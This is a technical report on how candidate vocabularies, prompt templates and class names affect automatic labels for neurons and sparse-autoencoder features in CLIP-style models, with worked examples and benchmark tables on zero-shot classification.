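# How Vocabulary and Prompt Templates Affect Automatic Labels for Neurons and Features

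## How does a vision-language model put a name to a neuron?

A neural network that classifies images is made up of layers, each with many units that respond more or less strongly to what an image contains. One unit may respond to dog faces, another to stripes, another to printed text. These roles arise in training rather than being assigned by engineers, so anyone who wants to know what the network has learned has to identify them afterwards. Automatic neuron labelling uses a program to give each unit a label, which is a word or short phrase that should describe what the unit responds to.

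Many such programs now use a vision-language model, usually CLIP or a successor, because it can compare any picture with any text. The program takes a list of candidate words, scores each word against the images that activate the unit, and keeps the word with the highest score. Researchers use the labels to search a network for particular knowledge, or to check whether a skin cancer classifier relies on the signs that doctors look for. But the label can only be a word from the list, and each word's score also depends on the sentence the program puts it in.

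### Neurons, channels and features

In a convolutional network, the unit is usually a channel. Each channel applies a small filter at every position of the image, producing a grid of numbers called the activation map. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) follows earlier work in calling a channel a neuron, and averages its map over all positions to get one number per image, the unit's activation. The last block of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 channels.

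Single neurons often make poor objects for naming, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) summarises, is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the sharing. In the version that Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, apply to CLIP, it takes a vector of activations $a$ with $d$ entries and computes

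$$\mathrm{SAE}(a) = W_D^{\top}\,\phi(W_E^{\top} a),$$

where $W_E$ spreads the vector over a much larger number of entries $h$, $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, and $W_D$ turns the result back into a vector of the original size. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the middle layer's activations,

$$\|\mathrm{SAE}(a)-a\|_2^2+\lambda_1\|\phi(W_E^{\top}a)\|_1,$$

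so that only a few of the $h$ entries are active for any one image. Each entry is a feature. It has an activation, which varies from image to image, and a fixed dictionary vector, its share of $W_D$, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that activation. Rao and colleagues expanded the 1,024 outputs of one CLIP image encoder into 8,192 features in this way. The penalty does not guarantee that a feature means anything to a person, and a feature arrives without a name just as a neuron does. "Unit" covers both from here on.

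### The ancestor: a fixed list, annotated by hand

Automatic labelling is older than CLIP. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several annotated image collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 visual concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most of these, people had marked the exact pixels that show the concept. The method treats each unit as a crude detector. It finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, keeps the regions above that level, $M_k$, and measures their overlap with the annotated regions $L_c$ of each concept $c$:

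$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}.$$

The sums run over the images. If the ratio exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector of the concept, and the concept with the highest ratio becomes its label.

The list limits this method, as Bau and colleagues note, because a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear its role. Their test with human raters shows the effect on units of AlexNet, an early image classifier, for which people had already agreed on a description. In the fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden's colours and textures were a good match for only a minority of the simple patterns those units respond to. Adding a concept to the list meant paying annotators to mark it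 in many images.

### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP removed that expense. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of an image and its accompanying text. It has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a string of text into a vector of the same length. Such a vector is an embedding. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings $u$ and $v$ agree in direction:

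$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. During training, the model receives a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Training then adjusts both encoders to make the $N$ true pairs more similar and the mismatched pairs less similar.

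A model trained like this can sort images into classes without specific training on those classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template, which is a sentence with a gap for the name, then encodes the sentences and the image and picks the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *CLIP*, OpenAI's introduction to the model, gives the example of sorting dogs from cats by comparing each picture with "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". Radford and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of each class over several templates, which is called a prompt ensemble.

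Similarities can be turned into probabilities with the softmax function. If $P_{i,m}$ is the similarity of image $x_i$ to text $t_m$, then

$$p(t_m\mid x_i)=\frac{e^{aP_{i,m}}}{\sum_{j} e^{aP_{i,j}}},$$

where the constant $a$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The sum in the denominator runs over every text on the list, so each probability depends on the competing words as well as on the image.

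### CLIP-Dissect in three steps

CLIP-Dissect extends zero-shot classification from finding a word for one image to finding a label that fits a neuron's pattern of responses over thousands of images. Its inputs are the network under study, a set of $N$ probing images, and a candidate vocabulary of $M$ words. The images need no annotation, and the words can come from a different source.

1. CLIP encodes all the images and all the words. The inner products of their embeddings fill a matrix $P$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. For embeddings of length one, the inner product is the cosine similarity. Row $i$ records how well each word fits image $x_i$.
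2. The network under study processes the same images. For unit $k$, its activations form a vector $q_k$ with $N$ entries, one per image.
3. A scoring rule compares $q_k$ with each column of $P$. The label is the word with the highest score, $t_l$ with $l=\arg\max_m \mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k;P)$.

CLIP describes the images without access to the inside of the network, and the activations determine which descriptions count towards a neuron's label. Oikarinen and Weng used this method to label five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

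The third step leaves open what "compare" means. The obvious rule, the cosine between $q_k$ and a column of $P$, works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng settled on a rule they call SoftWPMI, for soft weighted pointwise mutual information. It starts from the unit's most activating images and adds up the evidence for a word in them. From this it subtracts a measure of how well the word fits the top images of units in general. With $w_{ik}$ for the chance that image $x_i$ belongs among the examples of unit $k$, the score is

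$$\mathrm{sim}(t_m,q_k;P)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\bigl(1+w_{ik}\,[\,p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\,]\bigr)-\lambda\log p(t_m).$$

An image with weight 0 contributes $\log 1=0$, and an image with weight 1 contributes $\log p(t_m\mid x_i)$. By default, $a=10$ and $\lambda=1$, and the weight falls linearly from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have weight 0. Because the weights stay below 1, the top image can multiply a word's total by no less than 0.002, even if the word has almost no probability for that image. One odd image therefore cannot rule out a word that fits all the others.

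For the background term, CLIP-Dissect computes the same quantity for every unit in the layer and averages:

$$p(t_m)\approx\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j\in C}\;\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1+w_{ij}\,[\,p(t_m\mid x_i)-1\,]\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the set of units in the layer. A word that suits nearly every unit's images gets a large deduction. It also follows that a label is not a property of the unit alone, since the other units in the layer help to determine it.

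### A small example

Suppose there are three probing images and three candidate words. The numbers are invented. The second column is the unit's activation vector, and the last three columns are the matrix $P$.

| Image | Activation | "dog" | "animal" | "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Cow in a field | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

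To simplify the arithmetic, let the two most activating images have weight 1 and the third weight 0. For the dog on the lawn, the softmax with $a=10$ gives probabilities of 0.34 for "dog", 0.38 for "animal" and 0.28 for "grass". For the dog on the sofa, the probabilities are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13. Multiplying the two values for each word gives its fit to the unit's images. "Animal" has the highest product, so it would be the label on that evidence alone.

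The layer in this example also contains two other units. One has the dog on the lawn and the cow as its top images, and the other has the dog on the sofa and the cow. The same calculation for all three units gives the background term, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first column to the second.

| Word | Fit to this unit's images | Average fit over the three units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
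| "dog" | 0.1486 | 0.0931 | 0.47 |
| "animal" | 0.1643 | 0.1786 | −0.08 |
| "grass" | 0.0367 | 0.0635 | −0.55 |

Because "animal" fits everything in this layer, the deduction eliminates its lead and the label becomes "dog". The margin, which is the difference between the best and second-best scores, is 0.55. If the user removes "dog" from the list and repeats the calculation, the label becomes "animal".

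The scoring rule matters a great deal on real networks. Oikarinen and Weng tested four rules on the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each unit in that layer stands for one class, so the right name is known. When the vocabulary was the 1,000 class names, plain cosine gave the exact name for 10% of units and SoftWPMI for 77%, averaged over four sets of probing images.

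The probing images don't have to show the thing that the label names. With pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Apparently it is enough that the pictures that activate the unit most are also the ones that CLIP scores as most similar to "heron".

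### SemanticLens: average the images first

A different design reduces each unit to one point in CLIP's space. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that activate a unit most and crop each to the part that matters for the unit, using a method that traces the activation back to pixels. They then encode the crops and average the embeddings:

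$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{E}_k}\mathcal{F}(x).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_k$ is the set of crops and $\mathcal{F}$ is the image encoder. Averaging reduces the influence of backgrounds that differ from picture to picture, and in their ImageNet experiments about 30 images were enough for the average to stabilize. The label is the candidate whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to $\vartheta_k$, after subtracting the empty template's similarity to $\vartheta_k$.

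As the formula stands, the subtracted amount is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change which word comes first for a given unit. It does affect comparisons between units. It also affects which units get a name, because SemanticLens leaves a unit unlabelled if its best score stays below a threshold (0.025 in one experiment). Leaving units unlabelled is useful because it shows which ones to inspect by eye. Among the units of a ResNet that matched nothing on the list, Dreyer and colleagues found one that responded to palm trees and one that responded to watermarks, both of which appear alongside the class "ox" in the training data.

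Unlike CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens makes no deduction for words that fit everything. In the small example, if all embeddings have length one, ranking words by their similarity to the average image is the same as ranking them by their average over the first two rows of $P$. That average is 0.265 for "dog" and 0.270 for "animal". The label is therefore "animal", which differs from the earlier label even though the images, words and encoder are the same.

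Whatever the top images have in common also enters the average, whether or not the unit responds to it. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the case of a unit that responds to cartons and gets the label "cat", because cats so often sit in cartons. Their extension of SemanticLens pairs each top image $x^+$ with a similar image $x^-$ that activates the unit only weakly, such as a cat without a carton, and removes from the first embedding what it shares with the second:

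$$v=\phi(x^+)-\gamma\,\langle\phi(x^+),\phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-).$$

In this formula, $\phi$ gives a unit-length embedding, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. A large $\gamma$ can also remove part of the concept itself where carton and cat overlap in CLIP's embedding space. Bouanani and colleagues apply the procedure to both channels and SAE features. In a separate step, they use a generative model to write candidate descriptions from the images.

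### Discover-then-Name: skip the images

The features of a sparse autoencoder allow a shortcut if the autoencoder was trained on CLIP's own output. Its dictionary vectors then lie in the same space as CLIP's text embeddings, and Rao and colleagues compare the two directly. For a feature $c$ with dictionary vector $p_c$, the label is

$$s_c=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\cos\bigl(p_c,\mathcal{T}(v)\bigr),$$

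where $\mathcal{T}$ is the text encoder and $\mathcal{V}$ a vocabulary of the 20,000 most frequent English words. No probing images and no activations enter the naming step. The reasoning is that if the autoencoder really splits an image embedding into separate concepts, each piece should resemble the embedding of a word that CLIP has come to expect in the caption.

Training does not guarantee that, and it holds better for some features than for others. Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the top images and assigned names of 24 units, 15 of them SAE features. Names tended to be more accurate for features whose dictionary vector lay close to a word embedding. Other features had a clear common theme but still got a poor name, which they attributed partly to the vocabulary containing only single words. This method can't be used on an ordinary classifier, because its internal vectors have no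 such relation to text.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) builds sparse features into CLIP's training, so that both pictures and words can activate them. A feature can then take its name from the word that activates it most strongly in a vocabulary of 98,619 words.

### The choices a user makes

Six settings determine what label a unit gets. The table lists how the three main designs fill them in.

| Choice | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens | Discover-then-Name |
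|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate vocabulary | 20,000 common English words | Themed lists of colours, textures, animals, objects and so on | 20,000 common English words |
| Template | The word itself | Short phrases such as "a {word}" | The word itself |
| Prompt ensemble | None | Average over four templates | None |
| Encoder | A CLIP model, exchangeable | Mobile-CLIP for ordinary photographs | The CLIP model under study |
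| Probing images | Any unlabelled set; top 100 per unit count | About 30 top images per unit, cropped | None for naming |
| Scoring rule | SoftWPMI | Cosine with the average image, minus the empty template | Cosine with the dictionary vector |

The rest of this report is about the vocabulary, the template and the ensemble, which are choices of language. It covers the encoder, the probing images and the scoring rule only where an experiment varies them together with the wording, or where their effects give a sense of scale. In the ResNet-50 test, for example, changing the probing images from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet's validation set raised the share of exactly correct names under SoftWPMI from 46% to 95% with the same vocabulary.

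## How much do templates and prompt ensembles change zero-shot classification?

Most of what researchers know about the effect of templates comes from zero-shot image classification. Each image has a known class, so researchers can change only the wording of the template and count the errors.

The effect of prompt wording can be measured as an average gain or as a spread. The average gain is the rise in accuracy when a template or an ensemble replaces the bare class name. The spread is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of several wordings that a user might plausibly have chosen. Papers on classification mostly report the gain. The spread matters more for naming neurons, because there are usually no correct labels for finding the best template.

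### The first templates

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues describe two problems with using bare class names as prompts. First, some names are ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the bird, and "boxer" in a pet dataset means a dog breed, but a text encoder without context could take it to mean an athlete. Second, single words are unusual inputs for CLIP because the texts in its training data were usually full sentences. The template "A photo of a {label}." is more like a caption and makes clear that the text describes what is in an image. It raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points.

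Averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5 points. The 80 include "a bad photo of a {}.", "a photo of many {}.", "a tattoo of a {}." and "the plastic {}.". Templates and ensembles together improved accuracy by almost 5 points on average over 36 datasets, about as much as Radford and colleagues would have gained from four times the computing power. The improvement requires almost no extra computation, because the user computes the text embeddings once and reuses them for every image.

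How much of the gain comes from a single template and how much from the ensemble depends on the model. Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, repeated the ImageNet test with a smaller version of CLIP. Accuracy was 63.9% with bare names, 66.4% with "A photo of {}." and 68.3% with the 80 templates. The total gain of 4.4 points is close to the original figure, but here the single template accounts for 2.5 points, more than half.

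### How an ensemble is computed

For a class $c$ and $P$ templates, the standard procedure has four steps.

1. Put the class name into each template and encode the $P$ sentences.
2. Scale each embedding to length one. Call the results $t_{c,1},\dots,t_{c,P}$.
3. Average them to get $m_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} t_{c,p}$.
4. Scale $m_c$ to length one.

The resulting vector stands for the class. Its similarity to an image embedding $x$ of length one is

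$$s(x,c)=\frac{x\cdot m_c}{\|m_c\|}=\frac{1}{\|m_c\|}\cdot\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}x\cdot t_{c,p}.$$

This is the average of the $P$ separate similarities, divided by the length of the average vector. That length is 1 if all the templates give the same embedding, and it falls as the embeddings diverge. Dividing by it therefore favours classes whose embeddings vary a lot across templates.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two templates and that two classes each have an average similarity of 0.25 to an image. For the first class, the two sentence embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other, so their average has length 0.975. Dividing 0.25 by that length gives a score of 0.256. For the second class, the cosine similarity is 0.7, the length is 0.922 and the score is 0.271. The second class wins, although its sentences fit the image no better on average. The formula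 that Allingham and colleagues give omits the division by length, so the two classes would tie under it.

Radford and colleagues averaged the templates' embeddings, rather than the probabilities from a separate classifier for each template, because this leaves only one vector to store per class, however many templates are used.

The procedure has hardly changed since. *Clipstral* (2026), which presents an embedding model Mistral released in November 2026, describes the same averaging and scaling. It uses the original 80 templates for ImageNet, four variants of ImageNet and two other collections of everyday objects.

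### Seven templates on SigLIP 2

A shorter list of seven templates is a common alternative to the 80. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, tested each of the seven separately on SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model from 2025. They also tested the bare class name, the average of the seven templates, and the average of the seven plus the bare name. For each test, they report the difference from a 2023 version of OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart of CLIP, so OpenCLIP's scores can be calculated by subtraction. Scores are the percentage of ImageNet validation images classified correctly, with the same class names used throughout.

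| Text given to the encoder | SigLIP 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "{class name}" | 83.38 | 83.04 |
| "itap of a {class name}" | 84.53 | 83.95 |
| "a bad photo of the {class name}" | 83.97 | 83.27 |
| "a photo of the large {class name}" | 82.32 | 83.16 |
| "a photo of the small {class name}" | 81.75 | 83.15 |
| "art of the {class name}" | 81.35 | 81.16 |
| "a {class name} in a video game" | 80.01 | 82.72 |
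| "a origami {class name}" | 79.94 | 80.36 |
| Average of the seven templates | 85.03 | 84.54 |
| Average of the seven and the bare name | 85.09 | 84.56 |

"Itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture". The average of the seven templates scores about half a point higher than the best single template. It scores higher than the bare name by 1.7 points in SigLIP 2 and 1.5 in OpenCLIP.

The gain is smaller than the spread between the best and worst templates, which is 4.6 points of accuracy in SigLIP 2 and 3.6 in OpenCLIP. Five of the seven templates do worse than the bare name in SigLIP 2, so a template picked at random would be more likely to lower accuracy than raise it. Errors in ImageNet's labels do not explain the differences, since the spread in SigLIP 2 was still 4.3 points on a subset of images whose labels annotators agreed on.

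Nobody would choose the origami template for ordinary photographs, so it is fair to compare only the four templates that describe a photograph. Their spread is 2.8 points in SigLIP 2 and 0.8 in OpenCLIP. Most of this difference between the models comes from the words "large" and "small", which lower SigLIP 2's score by more than a point compared with the bare name and barely change OpenCLIP's.

The odd templates still improve the average when included. Instead of averaging, Volkov and colleagues also tried comparing each image with all 8,000 sentences (1,000 classes in eight wordings) and taking the class of the closest one. This scored 83.87%, more than a percentage point below averaging the same eight wordings. A single sentence that happens to lie close to an image can decide the result under this rule, while averaging reduces its influence.

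Templates with similar overall accuracy can also differ greatly on individual classes. For "polecat", the origami template reached 84% and the next best template only 52%, although ImageNet contains no origami polecats. Choosing the best template for each class after seeing the answers would raise accuracy to 89.96%, and choosing it for each image would raise it to 91.96%. These are upper bounds, and part of the gain probably comes from matching wrong labels. Only 32% of the polecat images are labeled correctly, and Volkov and colleagues observed that unexpected templates do well on classes with many wrong labels.

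### Where the spread is large

Templates can give more specific context for a narrow dataset than for ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of things. Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" helped on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, and that similar additions helped with food and aircraft. For satellite images they used variants of "a satellite photo of a {label}.", and for reading printed text they put quotation marks around the word.

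Such dataset-specific templates are now a convention. *Learning Generalizable Prompt for CLIP with Class Similarity Knowledge* (2025) adds one template for each of 11 datasets to the seven general templates, such as "a photo of a person doing [CLASS]." for human actions. The lists in *Clipstral* range from one template for flowers, pets and food to 48 for a collection of action videos.

Allingham and colleagues measured the effect of templates on ImageNet and 11 more specialised datasets. They tested CLIP and LiT, a 2022 model whose text encoder was trained to match an already trained image encoder. For each model, they compared four options: the bare class name, "A photo of {}.", the templates researchers had written by hand for that dataset, and a pool of 247 templates collected from the sets for all datasets. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst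 of the four.

| Dataset | What the classes are | CLIP | LiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC45 | Scenes seen from above | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| Oxford Pets | Cat and dog breeds | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| EuroSAT | Land use in satellite images | 7.7 | 26.4 |
| Oxford Flowers | Flower species | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals, tiny images | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Caltech101 | Objects | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| SUN397 | Places | 5.4 | 1.9 |
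| ImageNet | Objects and animals | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| DTD | Textures | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Cars196 | Car models | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Objects and animals, tiny images | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Food-101 | Dishes | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The advantage of the hand-made set over the generic template is clearest for images taken from above. On EuroSAT, LiT classified 25.8% of images correctly with bare names, 39.0% with "A photo of {}." and 52.2% with the hand-made set. On RESISC45, CLIP's accuracy was 53.7% with bare names, 56.0% with "A photo of {}." and 65.4% with the hand-made set, so the generic template missed most of the available gain.

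The large gap for pets and flowers has another cause. Most of the 247 templates in the pool were written for other kinds of pictures, and averaging does not cancel the damage when most templates are unsuitable. On the pet breeds, the pool gave CLIP an accuracy of 80.9%, which is lower than the 81.4% for bare names and 8 points below the hand-made set. On car models, even the most ordinary template, "A photo of {}.", lowered LiT's accuracy from 90.4% with the bare name to 82.1%.

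These gaps overstate what a user without labelled images could gain, because the people who wrote the hand-made sets tuned them on labelled images, over about a year according to Allingham and colleagues. The gaps are a better measure of how much a poor choice of templates can hurt classification.

More recent results on specialised images are similar, with exceptions. *Beyond Templates* (Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 versions of CLIP-style models, including SigLIP 2, on 12 collections of satellite and aerial images. Using several templates written for views from above consistently worked better than using the single template "a satellite image of a {class}". The two settings differ in both the number of templates and their wording, so it's unclear which caused the improvement.

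In medicine, *Jolia* (2026) compares models that detect abnormalities in three-dimensional CT scans, using eight templates. It measures AUROC, the probability that a model scores a scan with the abnormality higher than one without it. The best and worst templates differed by up to 24 points, with the large gaps mainly in versions of the Merlin and Pillar models. Jolia's own model and COLIPRI changed little. *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports only modest differences between using one template, averaging ten and taking the best match among ten. So a specialised subject does not by itself make a model sensitive to templates. The training text probably matters too, since COLIPRI's developers varied it during training with zero-shot use in mind.

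### When a template set breaks a model

The most extreme case comes from *Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, August 2026), which trained a CLIP-style model whose embeddings lie in a curved space, which suits hierarchies such as wholes and their parts. The paper compared this model with two earlier ones of the same type, HyCoCLIP and UNCHA, on 16 classification datasets.

The templates inherited from earlier work are short tags for three of these datasets, which cover food, birds and flowers. The food templates, for example, are "food : {}." and "food porn : {}.", and the only flower template is "flowers : {}.". Mahmood and colleagues ran all three models with these templates and again with "a photo of a {}.", keeping the templates for the other 13 datasets unchanged. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

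| Model | Three datasets, short tags | Three datasets, photo template | All 16, short tags | All 16, photo template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyCoCLIP | 33.09 | 35.90 | 44.82 | 45.33 |
| UNCHA | 33.90 | 37.86 | 46.69 | 47.41 |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.26 | 42.11 | 40.55 | 47.84 |

With the short tags, the new model does little better than random guessing, which would score just under 1% on these datasets. With the photo template, it is the best of the three models and moves from last to first in the comparison of all 16 datasets. Mahmood and colleagues disclose that their main results use the photo template for these three datasets, and their claim to the highest average depends on that choice.

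They suggest, but did not test, that the training text may be the cause, because it mostly contained phrases of several words and rarely anything like "flowers : rose." A collapse of this size is probably rare, since Hyper3-CLIP is a fairly small model that they trained from scratch, and the two older models' results changed by only 3 to 4 points. But because the short tags had caused no comparable failure in those older models, there was no sign of the problem in the templates themselves. Someone who had only the labels, and no answer key, might not have noticed the failure.

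### Choosing templates without labels

If the right template depends on the dataset and the model, it would help to find it automatically. Allingham and colleagues propose scoring each template in a pool using only unlabelled images. They start from the idea that, with a suitable template, each image should lie close to the text for at least one class. So for each template, they take each image's highest similarity to any class and average these values over the images.

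The score is misleading in this simple form. On ImageNet, the ten highest-scoring templates included "a example of a person practicing {}." and several more with the word "person". Allingham and colleagues say this happens because words for people are very common in the training captions, which raises their similarity to images in general, and because people appear in many test images whose class is something else.

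They correct for both by subtracting what each text scores on average. Let $x_n$ be the embedding of image $n$ and $t_{p,c}$ the embedding of class $c$ in template $p$. The corrected score is

$$s_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_c\Bigl[x_n\cdot t_{p,c}-\tfrac12\bigl(E^{\text{web}}_{p,c}+E^{\text{test}}_{p,c}\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $E^{\text{web}}_{p,c}$ is the average similarity of the text to 20,000 images from the web, and $E^{\text{test}}_{p,c}$ its average similarity to the test images. CLIP-Dissect's deduction for words that suit every unit follows the same reasoning. After the correction, the templates at the top of the list for RESISC45 all mention satellites.

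The scores can serve in two ways. One is to weight each template by the softmax of its score, which keeps the many poor templates from outweighing the few good ones. The other is to keep only templates whose score stands out from the rest of the pool, and to average those. Over all 16 datasets, the results for the two models in the earlier table were:

| Templates | CLIP | LiT |
|---|---|---|
| All 247, equal weights | 66.06 | 74.74 |
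| Hand-made set for each dataset | 67.29 | 76.51 |
| All 247, weighted by score | 67.44 | 76.79 |
| Selected by score | 67.73 | 77.38 |

Selection beat the hand-made sets on average for all eight encoders, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. The gains were larger for LiT, which makes sense because most of the hand-made templates date from the development of CLIP. Selection needs a threshold for how far a score must stand out, and Allingham and colleagues chose it by comparing accuracies, which requires labeled data. Weighting needs no threshold, but it beat the hand-made sets for only five of the eight encoders. Realistically, the method avoids the losses from a badly matched pool and performs about as well as careful manual work.

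Both versions give a template the same weight for every class. Dong, Ye and colleagues (*CARPRT*, 2026) argue that this is too coarse, since "an aerial view of" suits an airport but not an apple. In a first experiment on flower species, they used the true labels to estimate separate weights for each species. The best weights differed between species, and accuracy was higher than with one set shared by all species.

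Their method then works without the labels. It compares every image with every combination of template and class, and provisionally assigns the image to the class in the best-matching combination. For each class, a template gets more weight the better it matches the images assigned to that class. Dong and colleagues report higher accuracy than with shared weights on ten specialised datasets and on ImageNet and its variants. However, the provisional classes come from the same model whose wording problems the method is meant to fix, so if a template pulls images towards the wrong class, those images help set that class's weights.

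### Have newer models become less sensitive?

On ImageNet, the average gain from prompt ensembles has shrunk. Compared with bare class names, an ensemble added 4.4 points of accuracy for the CLIP model that Allingham and colleagues tested, 1.5 for OpenCLIP and 1.7 for SigLIP 2. Part of the decline is because better models leave fewer errors to correct. The ensemble removed 12% of the errors made with bare names for CLIP, 9% for OpenCLIP and 10% for SigLIP 2. This comparison is rough because the CLIP ensemble used 80 templates and the other two used seven. LiT is the exception, as its hand-made ensemble gained only 0.3 points on ImageNet, although the same model was extremely sensitive to prompts on satellite images.

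There is no sign that the spread between templates has shrunk. Results vary more across the seven templates in SigLIP 2 than in the older OpenCLIP, and the large gaps in CT models and Hyper3-CLIP were reported in 2026. One pair of models is too few to show a trend, and Volkov and colleagues did not test the single templates on the original CLIP, so the spread may have been even wider in 2021. But users can't assume that the choice of template won't affect a recent encoder's results.

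Wording also matters for some newer embedding models, which are built from generative models and accept a written instruction along with the image. *Clipstral* compares a neutral instruction, "Represent the user's input.", with task-specific instructions, such as identifying the pet breed. The task-specific instructions raised Qwen3-VL-Embedding's average accuracy over 18 image datasets from 65.2% to 69.5% for the smaller version and from 69.8% to 72.9% for the larger one. EmbeddingGemma 2 offers only fixed task prefixes, and the task-specific ones lowered its average accuracy from 69.8% to 69.0%.

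Accuracy can vary even more with the prompt for generative models that answer in words. *MYOPIA* (2026) reports accuracy for ten paraphrases of the same classification instruction. On German traffic signs, the best and worst paraphrases differed by 41.5 points for Qwen-VL and by 31.1 for a LLaMA model. The traffic-sign instruction used for the paper's main results was favourable for all three models tested. One of them scored 71% with it, compared with an average of 60% over the ten paraphrases.

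## How much do class names and added descriptions matter?

Most things have more than one name, so users also choose which one to put in a template, and they can add a description to it. Researchers have tested different names and descriptions in zero-shot classification, keeping the images and encoder the same, and found that both the name and the description affect accuracy. But a gain in accuracy doesn't show that the encoder used the added words as intended.

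### Three sets of names for ImageNet

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. OpenAI rewrote the class names to make them less ambiguous and closer to what the pictures show, and a later set revises OpenAI's names. Volkov and colleagues compared all three sets on SigLIP 2 and OpenCLIP. The table shows the percentage of validation images that each model classified correctly.

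| Class names | SigLIP 2, bare name | SigLIP 2, seven templates | OpenCLIP, bare name | OpenCLIP, seven templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 81.08 | not reported | 80.95 | not reported |
| OpenAI | 83.48 | 85.01 | 82.95 | 84.44 |
| Later revision | 83.38 | 85.03 | 83.04 | 84.54 |

Replacing the WordNet names with OpenAI's raises SigLIP 2's accuracy by 2.4 points. Averaging seven templates then adds another 1.5 points, so the names matter more than the averaging on this model. Better names help almost as much, by 2.3 points, on the images whose labels annotators agreed on. The second revision of the names made little difference, which suggests that the first had already fixed most of the harmful ones.

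For the original CLIP, Volkov and colleagues report only the combined effect of new names and averaged templates. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 69.8% to 77.0%, a gain of 7.2 points, compared with 3.9 for SigLIP 2. As with prompt ensembles alone, the gains are much closer when measured as a share of the original errors, at 24% for CLIP and 21% for SigLIP 2.

### Learning a name from pictures

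Parisot, Yang and McDonagh (2023), in *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models*, used images to learn class names, which people otherwise revise by guessing what wording will work with the encoder. A text encoder first turns each word into one or more vectors, called word embeddings, and then processes the whole sentence. Parisot and colleagues replaced the class name in "a photo of a {}." with a new word embedding, which started as the average of the vectors for the written name. They then adjusted this embedding using 16 labelled images per class and left the rest of CLIP unchanged.

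They tested this on 11 datasets and learned names for half of the classes in each. Average accuracy on those classes rose from 69.4% to 82.8%. A learned name is a vector that can store anything about the training images that helps to separate the classes, so better written names would not necessarily have produced the same 13-point gain. CoOp, an earlier method that keeps the written names and learns the words around them, reached 82.6%.

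When half of the classes had learned names and half had written ones, replacing the standard template with templates made for each dataset raised accuracy over all classes by 2.2 points. When every class had a learned name, the same change added only 0.6 points, so good templates help partly by making up for unclear names.

Parisot and colleagues also looked at which words the learned names ended up near, using an object detector built on CLIP and a reference list of 3,031 object names. They put each learned name and each reference name into the same template, encoded the sentences, and compared the encodings by cosine similarity.

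| Written name | Nearest reference names, with similarity |
|---|---|
| tricycle | rickshaw 0.67, cart 0.62 |
| arctic (a type of shoe) | boot 0.46, ski boot 0.30 |
| wall socket | outlet 0.62, power outlet 0.60 |
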